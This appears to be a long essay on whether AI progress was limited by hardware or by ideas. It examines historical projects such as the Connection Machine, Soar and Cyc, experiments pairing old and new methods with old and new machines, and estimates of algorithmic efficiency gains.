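Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, argued in 1981 that ordinary computers were too slow at searching semantic networks, the webs of linked concepts in which many AI programs stored knowledge. Answering even a simple question might require following a great many links, and ordinary computers followed them one at a time. Hillis wanted to give each small piece of memory its own processor, so that a search could spread along all the links at once. He founded Thinking Machines to build this computer, and the company's second model, the CM-2, had up to 65,536 very simple processors.

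In the CM-2, all the processors carried out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data. Tärnlund contrasts this with ICOT's machines, whose processors could each do something different. He says slow communication between processors also limited the Connection Machine, and concludes that the machine suited only particular kinds of problem.

Recollections of these computers are not always reliable. Goertzel and Goertzel describe the Cray Y-MP in Nevada as having thousands of processors that all had to do the same thing at once. Computerworld (1988) reports that the top model had eight processors, and Bell puts the largest Cray of 1992 at sixteen. The Goertzels' description fits the CM-2 much better. They also write that a Connection Machine's processors worked independently, which was true of the later CM-5 but not of the CM-2. Ben Goertzel may therefore have used a CM-5 in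 Australia.

The correction changes how his experience with the Cray counts as evidence. As he said, a Cray worked best when applying one operation to many numbers. But its processors could run separate programs, and the parts of a single program didn't all have to run in lockstep, so it was much closer to a fast ordinary computer than he remembered.

Moravec's experience with the CM-2 is better documented. In his reply to Hanson, he describes a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992, when he tried to run his robot-mapping program on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors. The program maps space as a grid of cells, and each sensor reading adds evidence about the cells along a line from the robot. The sensor readings and the map formed separate grids that had to line up differently each time, so the processors spent much of their time passing data to each other.

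The best result, after half a dozen arrangements, was about 40 MIPS, or roughly 10,000 useful instructions per second from each processor. Two Sun workstations like the 20 MIPS one on his desk would have done the same work for less money, and he could have used them whenever he liked. He says that other users had similar trouble and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. He thought the CM-5 would have been more practical, but the smallest cost a few million dollars, and he knew of no AI project that could afford one.

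(His desktop machine also raises a small question about the freeze. Moravec has AI researchers at 1 MIPS in 1990, and doubling every year would have brought them to 4 MIPS by 1992. Either he was unusually well equipped, or the freeze ended earlier than his chart shows.)

The Connection Machine may be only weak evidence against the hardware explanation. A few AI laboratories received these supercomputers and did not pull ahead, but if Moravec's doubling is typical, they had only about one year's lead over a colleague with a new workstation. In *Ultracomputers*, Bell calls the massively parallel machines of 1992 specialised because they suited only jobs that divide into large pieces with little need to communicate. A whole-mind system of the kind Goertzel wanted is close to the opposite, since its parts constantly affect one another.

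The result was very different on a job that suited the machine. Robert Creecy and colleagues, in *Trading MIPS and Memory for Knowledge Engineering* (1992), used a Connection Machine to sort people's written descriptions of their work into US census categories. The Census Bureau already had an expert system for this, a program whose rules specialists had spent years writing. Instead of using such rules, the new program stored more than 100,000 answers that clerks had already sorted, compared each new answer with all of them at once, and copied the category of the closest matches. It could handle more of the answers than the expert system, and the team built it in a few months.

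Moravec and Hanson never fully settled whether faster machines could make knowledge easier to collect. In this case they did, which supports Moravec. But the program also needed 100,000 answers that people had sorted by hand, and although the Census Bureau happened to have these, no office had a similar file of everyday common sense.

Goertzel says the company failed to produce a thinking machine because it had a magnificent hardware design but no equally detailed design for a mind. That seems right, and it applies to ICOT too. Both projects are therefore poor tests of the claim that good designs for minds already existed and lacked only the hardware, since neither project had such a design.

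### Soar

Soar did have a design, in which Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom wanted one cycle of matching rules and choosing actions to serve for every kind of thinking. They also gave Soar a single way of learning. When its rules don't settle what to do next, Soar treats the difficulty as a smaller problem to solve. Once it has a solution, it stores a new rule, called a chunk, which links the relevant features of the situation to the result. In a similar situation later, Soar applies the chunk instead of solving the problem again.

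By 1990 this had produced an embarrassing problem. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and Its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, by Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, showed that learning could make the program slower. The learned rules reduced the number of steps, but checking whether some of them applied took so long that the total running time went up.

Suppose a program is finding its way around a town where every junction connects to four others. After finding a route of ten streets, it learns a rule that begins "if this junction connects to a second, and the second to a third", and continues like that to the destination. To check whether the rule applies somewhere else, the program may have to follow every chain of ten connections, of which there are 4^10, or about a million. Applying the rule counts as a single step, but that step can involve the same search the program would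 do without the rule.

A faster computer helps little with this. One that is a thousand times as fast can handle chains only five streets longer, because 4^5 is 1,024. Tambe and his colleagues instead restricted a program's descriptions of the world to one value for each property of an object. Each condition in a rule then has at most one match, so checking ten conditions takes about ten steps. But the rules are less general, and the program has to learn more of them.

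Robert Doorenbos, also at Carnegie Mellon, later improved the matching procedure so that programs could learn 100,000 rules or more without slowing down much. Soar's builders had identified a speed problem and solved most of it with better methods, without waiting for faster hardware.

After that, Soar could do useful work on the machines of the 1990s. The largest demonstration was TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft. In a 1997 training exercise, it flew all the American fixed-wing planes for 48 hours, followed orders, and coordinated with other pilots. Programmers had written its more than 5,000 rules after studying how real pilots fly, and the program did not learn during the exercise.

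Ordinary computers are now well over ten thousand times as fast as the personal computers of 1990. Laird wants each of Soar's cycles to take no more than about 50 milliseconds, which is roughly how long he thinks the equivalent step takes in a person. In his 2022 introduction to Soar, he says it normally runs comfortably within that limit, even with large memories. Soar programs have controlled robots and learned dozens of simple games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English. These are real gains, and few other programs of this type can do as much, but they are tiny compared with a ten-thousandfold increase in speed.

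The most likely reason is that Soar has little use for the extra speed. Once a cycle takes less than 50 milliseconds, a faster processor is mostly idle. The program needs more knowledge to become more capable. Chunking adds little new knowledge, because a chunk mainly records what the program could already work out with more time. People have to provide the rest by writing rules or giving lessons. A neural network, by contrast, can use a faster machine to train on more examples with the same learning procedure.

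This is bad evidence for the hardware explanation in Soar's case, and fairly good evidence that the design lacked a way to acquire knowledge on a large scale. It isn't a clean test, because Laird's group also changed the design. From the 2000s on, they added memories for facts and past events, learning from rewards, and a form of mental imagery. They added these because the original architecture lacked abilities people have, so their revisions suggest that ideas were missing. Goertzel wrote in 2001 that Soar had retreated from general AI into experiments on thinking in limited fields. He was looking for money for a rival system at the time, but the description was mostly fair.

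### Cyc

Cyc began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. Bibel describes MCC's existence as a direct consequence of the Fifth Generation project. Cyc was MCC's most ambitious AI effort, and its approach was nearly the opposite of ICOT's. Lenat hired people to type in common-sense knowledge rather than asking for special computers.

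By 1995, the team had put in 100 person-years and entered about a million assertions. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history, *Cyc*, gives final totals of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour was ten times the 200 person-years Lenat and Feigenbaum had estimated.

These totals allow a rough check on the acceleration that Lenat expected. Up to 1995, each person-year produced about 10,000 assertions. The remaining 29 million assertions took 1,900 person-years, at about 15,000 per person-year. The rate rose by only about half over a period in which computers became thousands of times faster and Cyc's stock of knowledge grew thirtyfold. Assertions differ in difficulty, and the staff of Cycorp, the company that took over the project, also did many other things. But if Cyc had begun to learn mainly by reading, as planned, the rate should have risen far more.

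Cyc was held back by the lack of a program that could turn ordinary English into correct statements in its logical language, not by slow processors. Translating English this way takes a good deal of common sense, which the statements were supposed to provide. Lenat had foreseen this circularity and expected a large enough "seed" of hand-written knowledge to overcome it, but thirty million assertions were either too few or not the right kind.

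Computing power did matter for reasoning. Cyc's language can express almost anything a person can say in English, including statements about what someone believes or what would have happened otherwise. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus admit that a general reasoning program runs much too slowly with a language that expressive. More knowledge can slow it further. Each piece of knowledge added to Dendral had cut the search, but a common-sense fact may be relevant to thousands of different questions, so each fact the team added to Cyc also gave the reasoning program another thing to try.

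As with Soar, the builders found a remedy in software. They wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning procedures, each handling one sort of question quickly. One might follow chains of categories, so that Cyc can conclude that a poodle is an animal without considering everything it knows about poodles. Cyc now uses the slow general method only as a last resort. Lenat and Marcus say that this lets Cyc reason in real time, although people had to write each procedure by hand. This made Cyc fast enough for its owners to sell, but it still did not become a general AI.

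Their 2023 paper came out after language models had become popular. They argued that such models produce fluent answers that people can't trust, while Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and where each fact came from. They proposed combining the two and expected any trustworthy general AI to need both. A language model could suggest new facts for Cyc and translate between English and logic. Lenat had once expected Cyc's own knowledge to make those jobs possible. He died that August, so the paper was one of his last statements on the subject.

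Goertzel dismissed Cyc in 2001 as a "somewhat useful knowledge database" with an ordinary reasoning program attached. That understates the quality of its reasoning, but he was right that the project had stopped moving towards an independent mind. Cyc's history supports the knowledge explanation, though in a form its founder would not have liked. The program lacked knowledge, as he said, but people could not write it down by hand fast enough. Language models later got around this limit, but only with enormous computing power.

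### Why four cases settle so little

Four projects are a small sample, and they are well known partly because they were large and disappointing, so other examples could lead to a different conclusion. The neural network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 also ran on unusual hardware, chips made for video games, and in that case the ability came quickly. Including it would make the hardware explanation look much stronger.

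The hardware was also small compared with the supposed shortage. Against Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for a human mind, ICOT's machine fell short by a factor of 10,000 even if it delivered the equivalent of 10,000 MIPS, and his CM-2 at 40 MIPS fell short by a factor of 2.5 million. If he was right about the requirement, neither project came close to testing whether enough computing would produce general AI. They tested whether a modest lead in computing brings modest progress. Soar and Cyc eventually ran on much faster machines, but their builders chose the basic designs in the 1980s, when a design that needed a thousand times more computing would have been useless. Poor hardware may have shaped those designs in ways that later hardware could not undo.

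The most serious difficulty is that a mind probably needs several things at once. Suppose it needs fast hardware, a great deal of knowledge and a good design, and that a project missing any of these fails. A project with fast hardware could then fail because it lacked knowledge, a good design or both. Its failure would show only that fast hardware is not enough, and hardly anyone claimed it was. Cyc's failure likewise shows only that 30 million hand-written assertions were not enough for a program like Cyc.

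Partial successes are more informative, because the builders could see what changed. ICOT's theorem prover got its first results from speed and lost its lead to better methods. The census program did well because it had fast hardware and a large file of examples. A new restriction on Soar's rules overcame its matching problem, even though computers had hardly improved. However, all of these tasks are narrow, and nobody ran the same program with the same data on machines decades apart for any of them.

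## Running new methods on old machines and old methods on new ones

Many old programs and old computers still work, and people have begun to run new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. The programs in these experiments solve logic puzzles, play chess, read digits or write very short stories. They are far from general AI, but people can measure how well they do.

### Four combinations

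The test needs an old and a new method, an old and a new machine, and the same set of problems for all four combinations. The table below gives invented results for 100 problems.

| Problems solved (invented numbers) | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 20 |
| New method | 30 | 90 |

The two rows differ because the method matters, and the two columns differ because the machine matters too. The faster machine solves 10 more problems with the old method, and the better method solves 20 more on the old machine. If these gains added up, the new method on the new machine would solve 40 problems, but it solves 90. Statisticians call the extra 50 an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other has also been made.

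Some interactions disappear if one multiplies the gains instead of adding them. The machine doubles the old method's score and the new method triples it, so one might expect the two together to give a sixfold gain, or 60 problems. The actual result of 90 is higher than that too. An interaction can also go the other way. If the new method solved only 35 problems on the new machine, the two improvements would overlap, for example because both helped with the same problems.

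The new method's performance on the old machine is the interesting result for the history of AI, because it measures what people could have done with their computers if they had known the method. It doesn't show whether they could have found the method using those computers.

### Twenty years of logic puzzles

The most complete experiment of this kind concerns SAT, short for satisfiability. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on statements that can be true or false, such as "A or B is true" and "A and C are not both true". A solver is a program that tries to find a way to meet all the conditions or prove that there isn't one. Engineers use solvers to check computer chip designs. Trying every combination of true and false is impractical, since even 100 statements have about 10^30 combinations.

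*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on 200 problems. Each solver ran on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019, with 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems the solvers in each group finished on average.

| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
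| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The paper mainly compares new solvers on the old machine with old solvers on the new one. The new solvers score slightly higher, 94 to 80, and the paper concludes that better methods have mattered at least as much as better hardware. But both scores are far below the 191 that new solvers reach on the new machine. Much of the progress came from combining better methods with better hardware, since adding their separate gains to the starting score of 53 gives only 121, and multiplying them gives about 142.

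The individual solvers behaved more oddly. MapleSat19, which had won a major competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the 2019 computer, more than any other solver and 119 more than Grasp, a solver from 1996. On the 1999 computer, MapleSat19 solved 77 problems and Grasp solved 73, so 23 years of work on solvers gained only four problems there. Fichte and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect MapleSat19's data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and its heavy tuning to modern hardware.

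Faster hardware also helped some old methods much more than others. Grasp solved only three more problems on the new computer, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. All six solvers learn from dead ends. When guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver works out which ones caused it and records a new condition to avoid repeating them. The team also tried a solver by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that backs up from dead ends without learning anything. It solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress didn't help it. When another program simplified the problems first, the same solver went from 4 to 45.

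The team rejected many recent competition problems because they were too big for the 1999 computer, and limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory and one processor at a time. These choices make the new hardware look less valuable than it is. Solver developers had also long used this set of problems for tuning, which probably favoured the newer solvers.

### A chess champion on a 1994 processor

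Chess was Moravec's best example of hardware driving progress, so running a strong modern program on an old machine tests his view directly. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an essay from August 2020, estimated that the free program Stockfish would play at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a PC processor sold in 1994. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer to reach that level. The follow-up essay, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives Stockfish a rating of 3,400 with the computing power of 2020 and about 3,000 with that of a 1997 PC. A gap of 400 points means the weaker side can expect about one point in eleven games. Faster hardware therefore still makes a large difference, but the methods of 2020 would have won the 1997 match without special chips.

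These ratings cover two of the four combinations of program and machine. A full test would also need the ratings of a 1997 program on both machines. The author got the old-machine ratings by reducing the program's computing allowance to what an old processor could supply, so they depend on how accurately the author estimated that amount.

The result counts against the claim that a chess champion needed a supercomputer. It is weaker evidence against the claim that computing power sets the pace of progress, because Stockfish's developers relied on fast computers to improve it. They generally accept a change only after the new version has beaten the old one over a long series of test games, played on volunteers' computers. Suppose one change needs 50,000 games of two minutes each. Those games would take 69 days on a single computer. Games of the same quality would take about 190 years on a computer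 a thousand times slower. With slower computers, the developers could have shortened the games or accepted more mistakes about which changes help, but they would still have tested far fewer ideas.

According to the first essay, chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than Stockfish's older kind of search does. Someone comparing the two approaches on a 486 would have had good reason to give up on neural networks.

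### Reading digits in 1989 and 2022

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rebuilt LeCun's digit-reading network from the paper that LeCun and his colleagues published in 1989. The original images seem to be lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking digits from a later collection. The network has fewer than 10,000 adjustable settings and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels.

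Training the original network had taken three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop trained the rebuilt one in about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times as fast. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. Some of that difference probably comes from the substitute images. The extra speed can't explain any of it, because both networks went through their training images 23 times. This is the clearest case of an old method on a new machine doing about the same work in less time.

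Karpathy then added methods that researchers had worked out or adopted since 1989, keeping the network's size and the number of original images the same. He changed the formula that scores the network's mistakes and the procedure that adjusts its settings. He also shifted the images by up to one pixel in each direction, so that the network saw slightly different versions of them. Finally, he added a simpler rule for when the artificial neurons respond, along with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. Errors fell from 82 to 32. The new methods needed about four times as much training. That would have taken almost 12 days on the Sun, so in this case researchers in 1989 had a fast enough machine but lacked the ideas.

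He also tried more training images, which gives another set of four combinations, this time of methods and data.

| Test digits misread, out of 2,007 | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| 2022 methods | 32 | 24 |

If the separate gains simply added up, the last cell would show only 4 errors, so the gains overlap. This makes sense because shifted images, dropout and a larger training set all help to stop a network from memorising its training images. In SAT solving, by contrast, the two improvements made each other more valuable.

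Apart from the cost of labelling it, the extra data would have been slow to train on in 1989. Karpathy ran the old method through the 50,000 images 100 times, about 30 times as many image presentations as in the original training. On the Sun, that would have taken about three months.

The experiment also understates the computing needed to find new methods. Karpathy already knew which changes were likely to work. A hundred three-day trials on the Sun would have taken 300 days, while a hundred 90-second trials take two and a half hours. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, a paper for a chip designers' conference, LeCun himself (2019) wrote that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

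After making these changes, Karpathy began to run out of easy improvements. He expected further large gains to require a bigger network, and thought that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. Several important later inventions mainly help much larger networks. These are scale-dependent improvements, meaning better methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. A researcher with the 1989 network could easily have tried them and discarded them.

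### Language models on old PCs

People have also run language models on very old computers. Yeo (2025), a retrocomputing enthusiast, ran several small models under DOS, a PC operating system from the 1980s. The smallest, which has 260,000 parameters and writes simple stories, produced about two tokens a second on a 66 MHz 486 and 927 on a desktop computer from 2024. The desktop was only about 450 times as fast, probably because a DOS program of this kind leaves most of a modern computer idle. A model with 15 million parameters produced about one token every two seconds on a 1996 laptop.

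Broadly capable models are much harder to run. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes tests on a Pentium II bought on eBay for £118.88. The company estimates that the machine would produce 0.0093 tokens a second with Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose model from Meta with about a billion settings. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take three hours. According to KOCPC, someone ran a version of Llama 3.2 three times as large on a Pentium 4, a processor from the 2000s, and it took nearly 33 minutes to answer a question about what a Pentium 4 was. point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* reports running a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion settings on a server from about 2016. A small model helped by drafting text for the large one to check.

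These experiments show that general-purpose models can run, though slowly, on much older machines than most people would expect. None of them comes close to running a broadly capable program at a useful speed on a 1990 workstation.

Training a language model takes far more computing than running it. For each setting in a typical model, producing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six operations per setting for every token of training text, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to work out how to adjust each setting. Training on a billion tokens therefore takes as much computing as producing about three billion. EXO Labs' Pentium II produced 39 tokens a second with the smallest story model and about one a second with the 15-million-setting model. At those speeds, training on a billion tokens would take about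 two and a half years with the smaller model and over 90 years with the larger.

In an online discussion of these experiments, a commenter named rahen argued that people could have trained the models in the 1990s on a Cray supercomputer or, given time, on a good workstation. Rahen thought the field lacked the right conception of the problem and the data, not computing power. The claim about training is believable for the smallest model, but a workstation of the time would have been far too slow for the others. The data would also have been a serious problem, because these small models learned from stories that much larger language models wrote.

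One hobbyist has trained a transformer, the design behind modern language models, on a computer from the 1970s. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) identifies him as Damien and the computer as a PDP-11, a common minicomputer of the period. His transformer learns to reverse a string of eight digits. It has 1,216 adjustable settings, fits in 32 kilobytes of memory, and takes about three and a half minutes to train on a PDP-11 from 1979, according to a summary on daily.dev. According to another daily.dev summary, he saved computing power by using whole numbers instead of decimals, looking up exponentials and logarithms in ready-made tables, and setting the size of each layer's adjustments by hand.

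So a computer of 1979 could train a transformer to reverse eight digits. But any programmer at the time could have reversed them with a few lines of ordinary code, and nothing about the result would have suggested that a much larger transformer could hold a conversation.

### Old supercomputers and recent training runs

These experiments mostly use ordinary machines, but the largest computers of the past were thousands of times faster. We can estimate how long one of them would have taken to train a modern network by dividing the network's training compute by the computer's speed.

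The network AlexNet won the 2012 image-recognition contest. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, was one of the first language models to write fairly convincing paragraphs. Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and training the largest GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10^21, about 4,000 times as much.

The fastest computer of 1997 was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories for roughly $50 million. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives its speed as 1.068 × 10^12 FLOP/s on a standard test. The 2008 machine in the comparison is IBM's BlueGene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The blogger dynomight describes it as the most powerful computer from 2004 to 2008 and gives its price as $290 million. Its speed was 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s in late 2005 and later doubled.

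| | Price | AlexNet | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1997 | about $50 million | 5 days | 56 years |
| BlueGene/L, early 2008 | $290 million | 14 minutes | 39 days |

The GPT-2 figures are uncertain because OpenAI never published its training compute. The estimates that dynomight collected run from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which would take between four days and seven weeks on BlueGene/L. Smaller versions need much less compute. Karpathy later wrote a program that trains the smallest GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). By the rule of six operations per setting per token, that run takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or around 12 weeks on ASCI Red.

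For AlexNet, at least, enough computing power existed 15 years before anyone used it this way, but hardly any AI researcher had access to it. A 500 MIPS machine, the kind Moravec thought typical for AI in 1998, would have needed about 30 years to train AlexNet, even at one operation per instruction. The answer to Hanson's question about whose computer sets the pace changes the training time by a factor of about 2,000.

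In 2012, the Toronto group trained AlexNet in five or six days on two graphics chips. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) gives a price of around $300 per chip, so the pair cost about $600. ASCI Red would have done the job in about the same time for over 80,000 times the price. Sequoia, the fastest computer in June 2012, ran at 16.32 × 10^15 FLOP/s according to R&D World, and could have trained AlexNet in 29 seconds at that speed. AlexNet appeared when a small group of researchers could afford the computing power, long after the largest laboratories could have supplied it.

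Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated the largest training run that AlexNet's chips could have supported with an unlimited budget. They found that 16 million of these chips could have done 10^26 FLOP in three months, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. The chips alone would have cost about $5 billion. The estimate assumes ideal conditions and relies on guesses about some of the hardware's properties. It also assumes that someone in 2012 knew how to divide one training run among 16 million chips.

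### What the division leaves out

The speeds in the table come from a test of solving a huge system of equations, which supercomputers do well. Training a neural network would have used the machines less efficiently. At a tenth of the measured speed, training AlexNet would have taken seven weeks on ASCI Red, and training GPT-2 would have taken 13 months on BlueGene/L.

ASCI Red seems to have had enough total memory to train the largest GPT-2, but that memory was divided among more than 9,000 processors. Wikipedia's *ASCI Red* lists 1,212 gigabytes for the machine, or little more than 100 megabytes per processor. The model's parameters alone take up about 6 gigabytes, and training needs several times that. Programmers would have had to split the network across many processors and keep the parts synchronized, and the software that now handles such splitting for neural networks did not exist.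 Moravec's trouble with the Connection Machine suggests how badly this could have gone.

Data would have been a bigger problem. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and nobody had a collection like that in 1997. GPT-2 learned from about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that users had linked to and voted for on Reddit, a discussion site that opened in 2005. One of dynomight's readers doubted that people could have gathered enough text then, and there is much more reason to doubt it for 1997.

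The division also covers only one successful run by people who already know the method. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing used to develop 36 methods found in two recent families of language models. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly five times Epoch AI's figure for training the final model. ASCI Red would have needed 14 months to run them, and BlueGene/L less than a day. These figures leave out unpublished failed attempts and the earlier research that the work built on.

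Some of Barnett's results are encouraging for people with small computers. A quarter of the methods took almost no computing to develop, though some of these required a lot of hardware to test. About half could have been developed under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute. Barnett adds that researchers with less computing would probably have used it more carefully, so the amounts actually used are not minimum requirements. This evidence suggests that someone with BlueGene/L in 2008 could have done many of the experiments behind GPT-2, though perhaps not all the failed ones.

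But nobody in 2008 knew that the experiments were worth doing. Dynomight imagines people who have lost all modern knowledge of AI except that 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a useful text generator, and he thinks they would build one sooner than we did. In reality, cheaper computing let people try slightly larger models, and good results attracted more researchers and money, which made still larger models possible. BlueGene/L cost $290 million and belonged to a laboratory that worked on nuclear weapons. A language researcher who wanted to borrow it for 39 days would have needed a very good argument, and the most convincing evidence would have been a smaller model that already worked.

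## Whether ideas and computing power can be counted separately

The idea behind GPT-2 became convincing only after cheaper computing had let researchers build smaller models that worked. If good ideas usually arise this way, asking how much of AI's progress came from ideas and how much from machines may be a mistake. Several groups have still tried to measure the two shares, and their estimates of how fast methods improve range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year.

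### Sutton and Brooks

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the view that ideas follow computing. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten everything else by a wide margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Most researchers work as if the computing available to their program will never grow, which makes building in human knowledge of the task the natural way to improve it. But far more computing becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

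Suppose that adding expert knowledge improves a program as much as running it on a machine four times as fast. If affordable machines double in speed every 18 months, a program without that knowledge catches up in three years. But the first program could also move to the faster machine and keep its lead. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on his claim that built-in knowledge tends to complicate programs in ways that stop them from making good use of extra computing.

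His examples include chess, Go and computer vision (Bailey, *The Wrong Classroom*, 2019). In chess, according to Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026), brute-force search on special hardware beat programs that relied on expert knowledge. But Stockfish's estimated strength on a 1994 PC suggests that better programming could have replaced most of that hardware, which weakens the example.

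About a week later, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had overlooked how much human ingenuity the successful programs contained. The designers of convolutional networks, for instance, built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computing. People also choose the network and the training procedure, and they label the training pictures. Brooks considered labelling millions of pictures as much a way of building in knowledge as programming it directly.

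He also gave an example of what can happen when designers leave something out. A network trained for self-driving cars misread a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. The network had not learned this from tens of millions of pictures.

His other objections were about the resources required. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, while a person may learn the same thing from a handful of examples. Chips were improving more slowly, and a self-driving car already used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. Chip makers were responding by designing chips for particular networks, which made those networks harder to change. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including the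 human work.

Events since 2019 have mostly favoured Sutton on how much knowledge designers must build in. Image transformers have much less built-in knowledge of how objects can move around the frame than convolutional networks do, but they perform as well when trained on hundreds of millions of images. With fewer images they tend to do worse, so Brooks was right that systems with less built-in knowledge need a lot more resources to train. Training runs kept growing even though individual chips improved more slowly, because companies bought many more chips.

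Sutton and Brooks disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Sutton claims only that ideas which exploit computing outlast the others, not that computing works without ideas, and Brooks doesn't deny that computing helped. But Brooks's reply makes it hard to divide the credit between ideas and computing. The transformer, for example, is plainly a human idea, yet its inventors valued it partly because it made good use of the chips they had.

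### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls one version of this problem the hardware lottery. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are her main example. By 1989 researchers had both back-propagation and convolutional networks, but ordinary processors were slow at the large blocks of multiplication these needed. The programming languages AI researchers favoured, LISP and Prolog, were also awkward for networks, though convenient for logic. Graphics chips later made the arithmetic fast. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

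Goertzel complains that graphics chips helped his rivals far more than him, which is an example of losing the same lottery. It is hard to know how many good ideas lost this way, since nobody has built the machines that would have suited them. Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest thing to a test, because its engineers did build machines for logic programs. The programs ran much faster but did not become much more general, so a lack of suitable hardware was not the only reason that idea lost.

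The lottery also makes measurement harder. Comparisons of methods usually count arithmetic operations, as if hardware ran every method equally efficiently. Before 2017 the leading design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, so it uses much more of a graphics chip's capacity. Counting only operations leaves out this advantage.

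### Effective compute

The usual way to measure the two contributions starts from a simple formula:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

Physical compute is the number of operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how few operations a method needs to match the result of an earlier method. If a company uses ten times as many operations as last year, and a method that needs only a third as many for the same result, its effective compute, the product of the two, has grown thirtyfold.

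Since the two factors multiply, people usually divide the credit by counting doublings. A tenfold increase in compute is about 3.3 doublings and a threefold gain from better ideas is about 1.6, so in this example compute gets two-thirds of the credit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a forecast of how fast AI might improve once it does its own research, assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from better software.

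Researchers can usually work out physical compute from a developer's chips and training time, but they can't observe efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in AI models the extra compute explains and attribute the rest to better methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that economists measure productivity in much the same way. The weakness of this approach is that the remainder also includes anything else that improves models, such as cleaner training data.

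The standard estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Anson Ho and others (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of almost three each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain over the whole period at about 22,000-fold. But newer models were bigger as well as built with better methods, so the two effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could make the estimate about ten times smaller.

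Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a partial way around it. They used 1,324 results from 38 tests to give each of 179 models a single capability score. To see what compute does by itself, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes. Within each family, they expected the score to follow a straight line:

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

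Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is how good the recipe is. The average k for three model families was 0.168. With k set to that value, the calculated b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable of the other models. To get the same improvement without better recipes, developers would have needed to multiply their compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

This result depends heavily on k, and the three families contain only twelve models, all from one company. Two of the families imply that efficiency improves four- or fivefold a year, but the third implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range is 1 to 50.

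*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a still higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. This is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing achievement falls. It includes improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason at length before answering. Such a model uses more compute for every answer, which may offset part of the saving in training. One reader in the LessWrong discussion thought the figure was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests.

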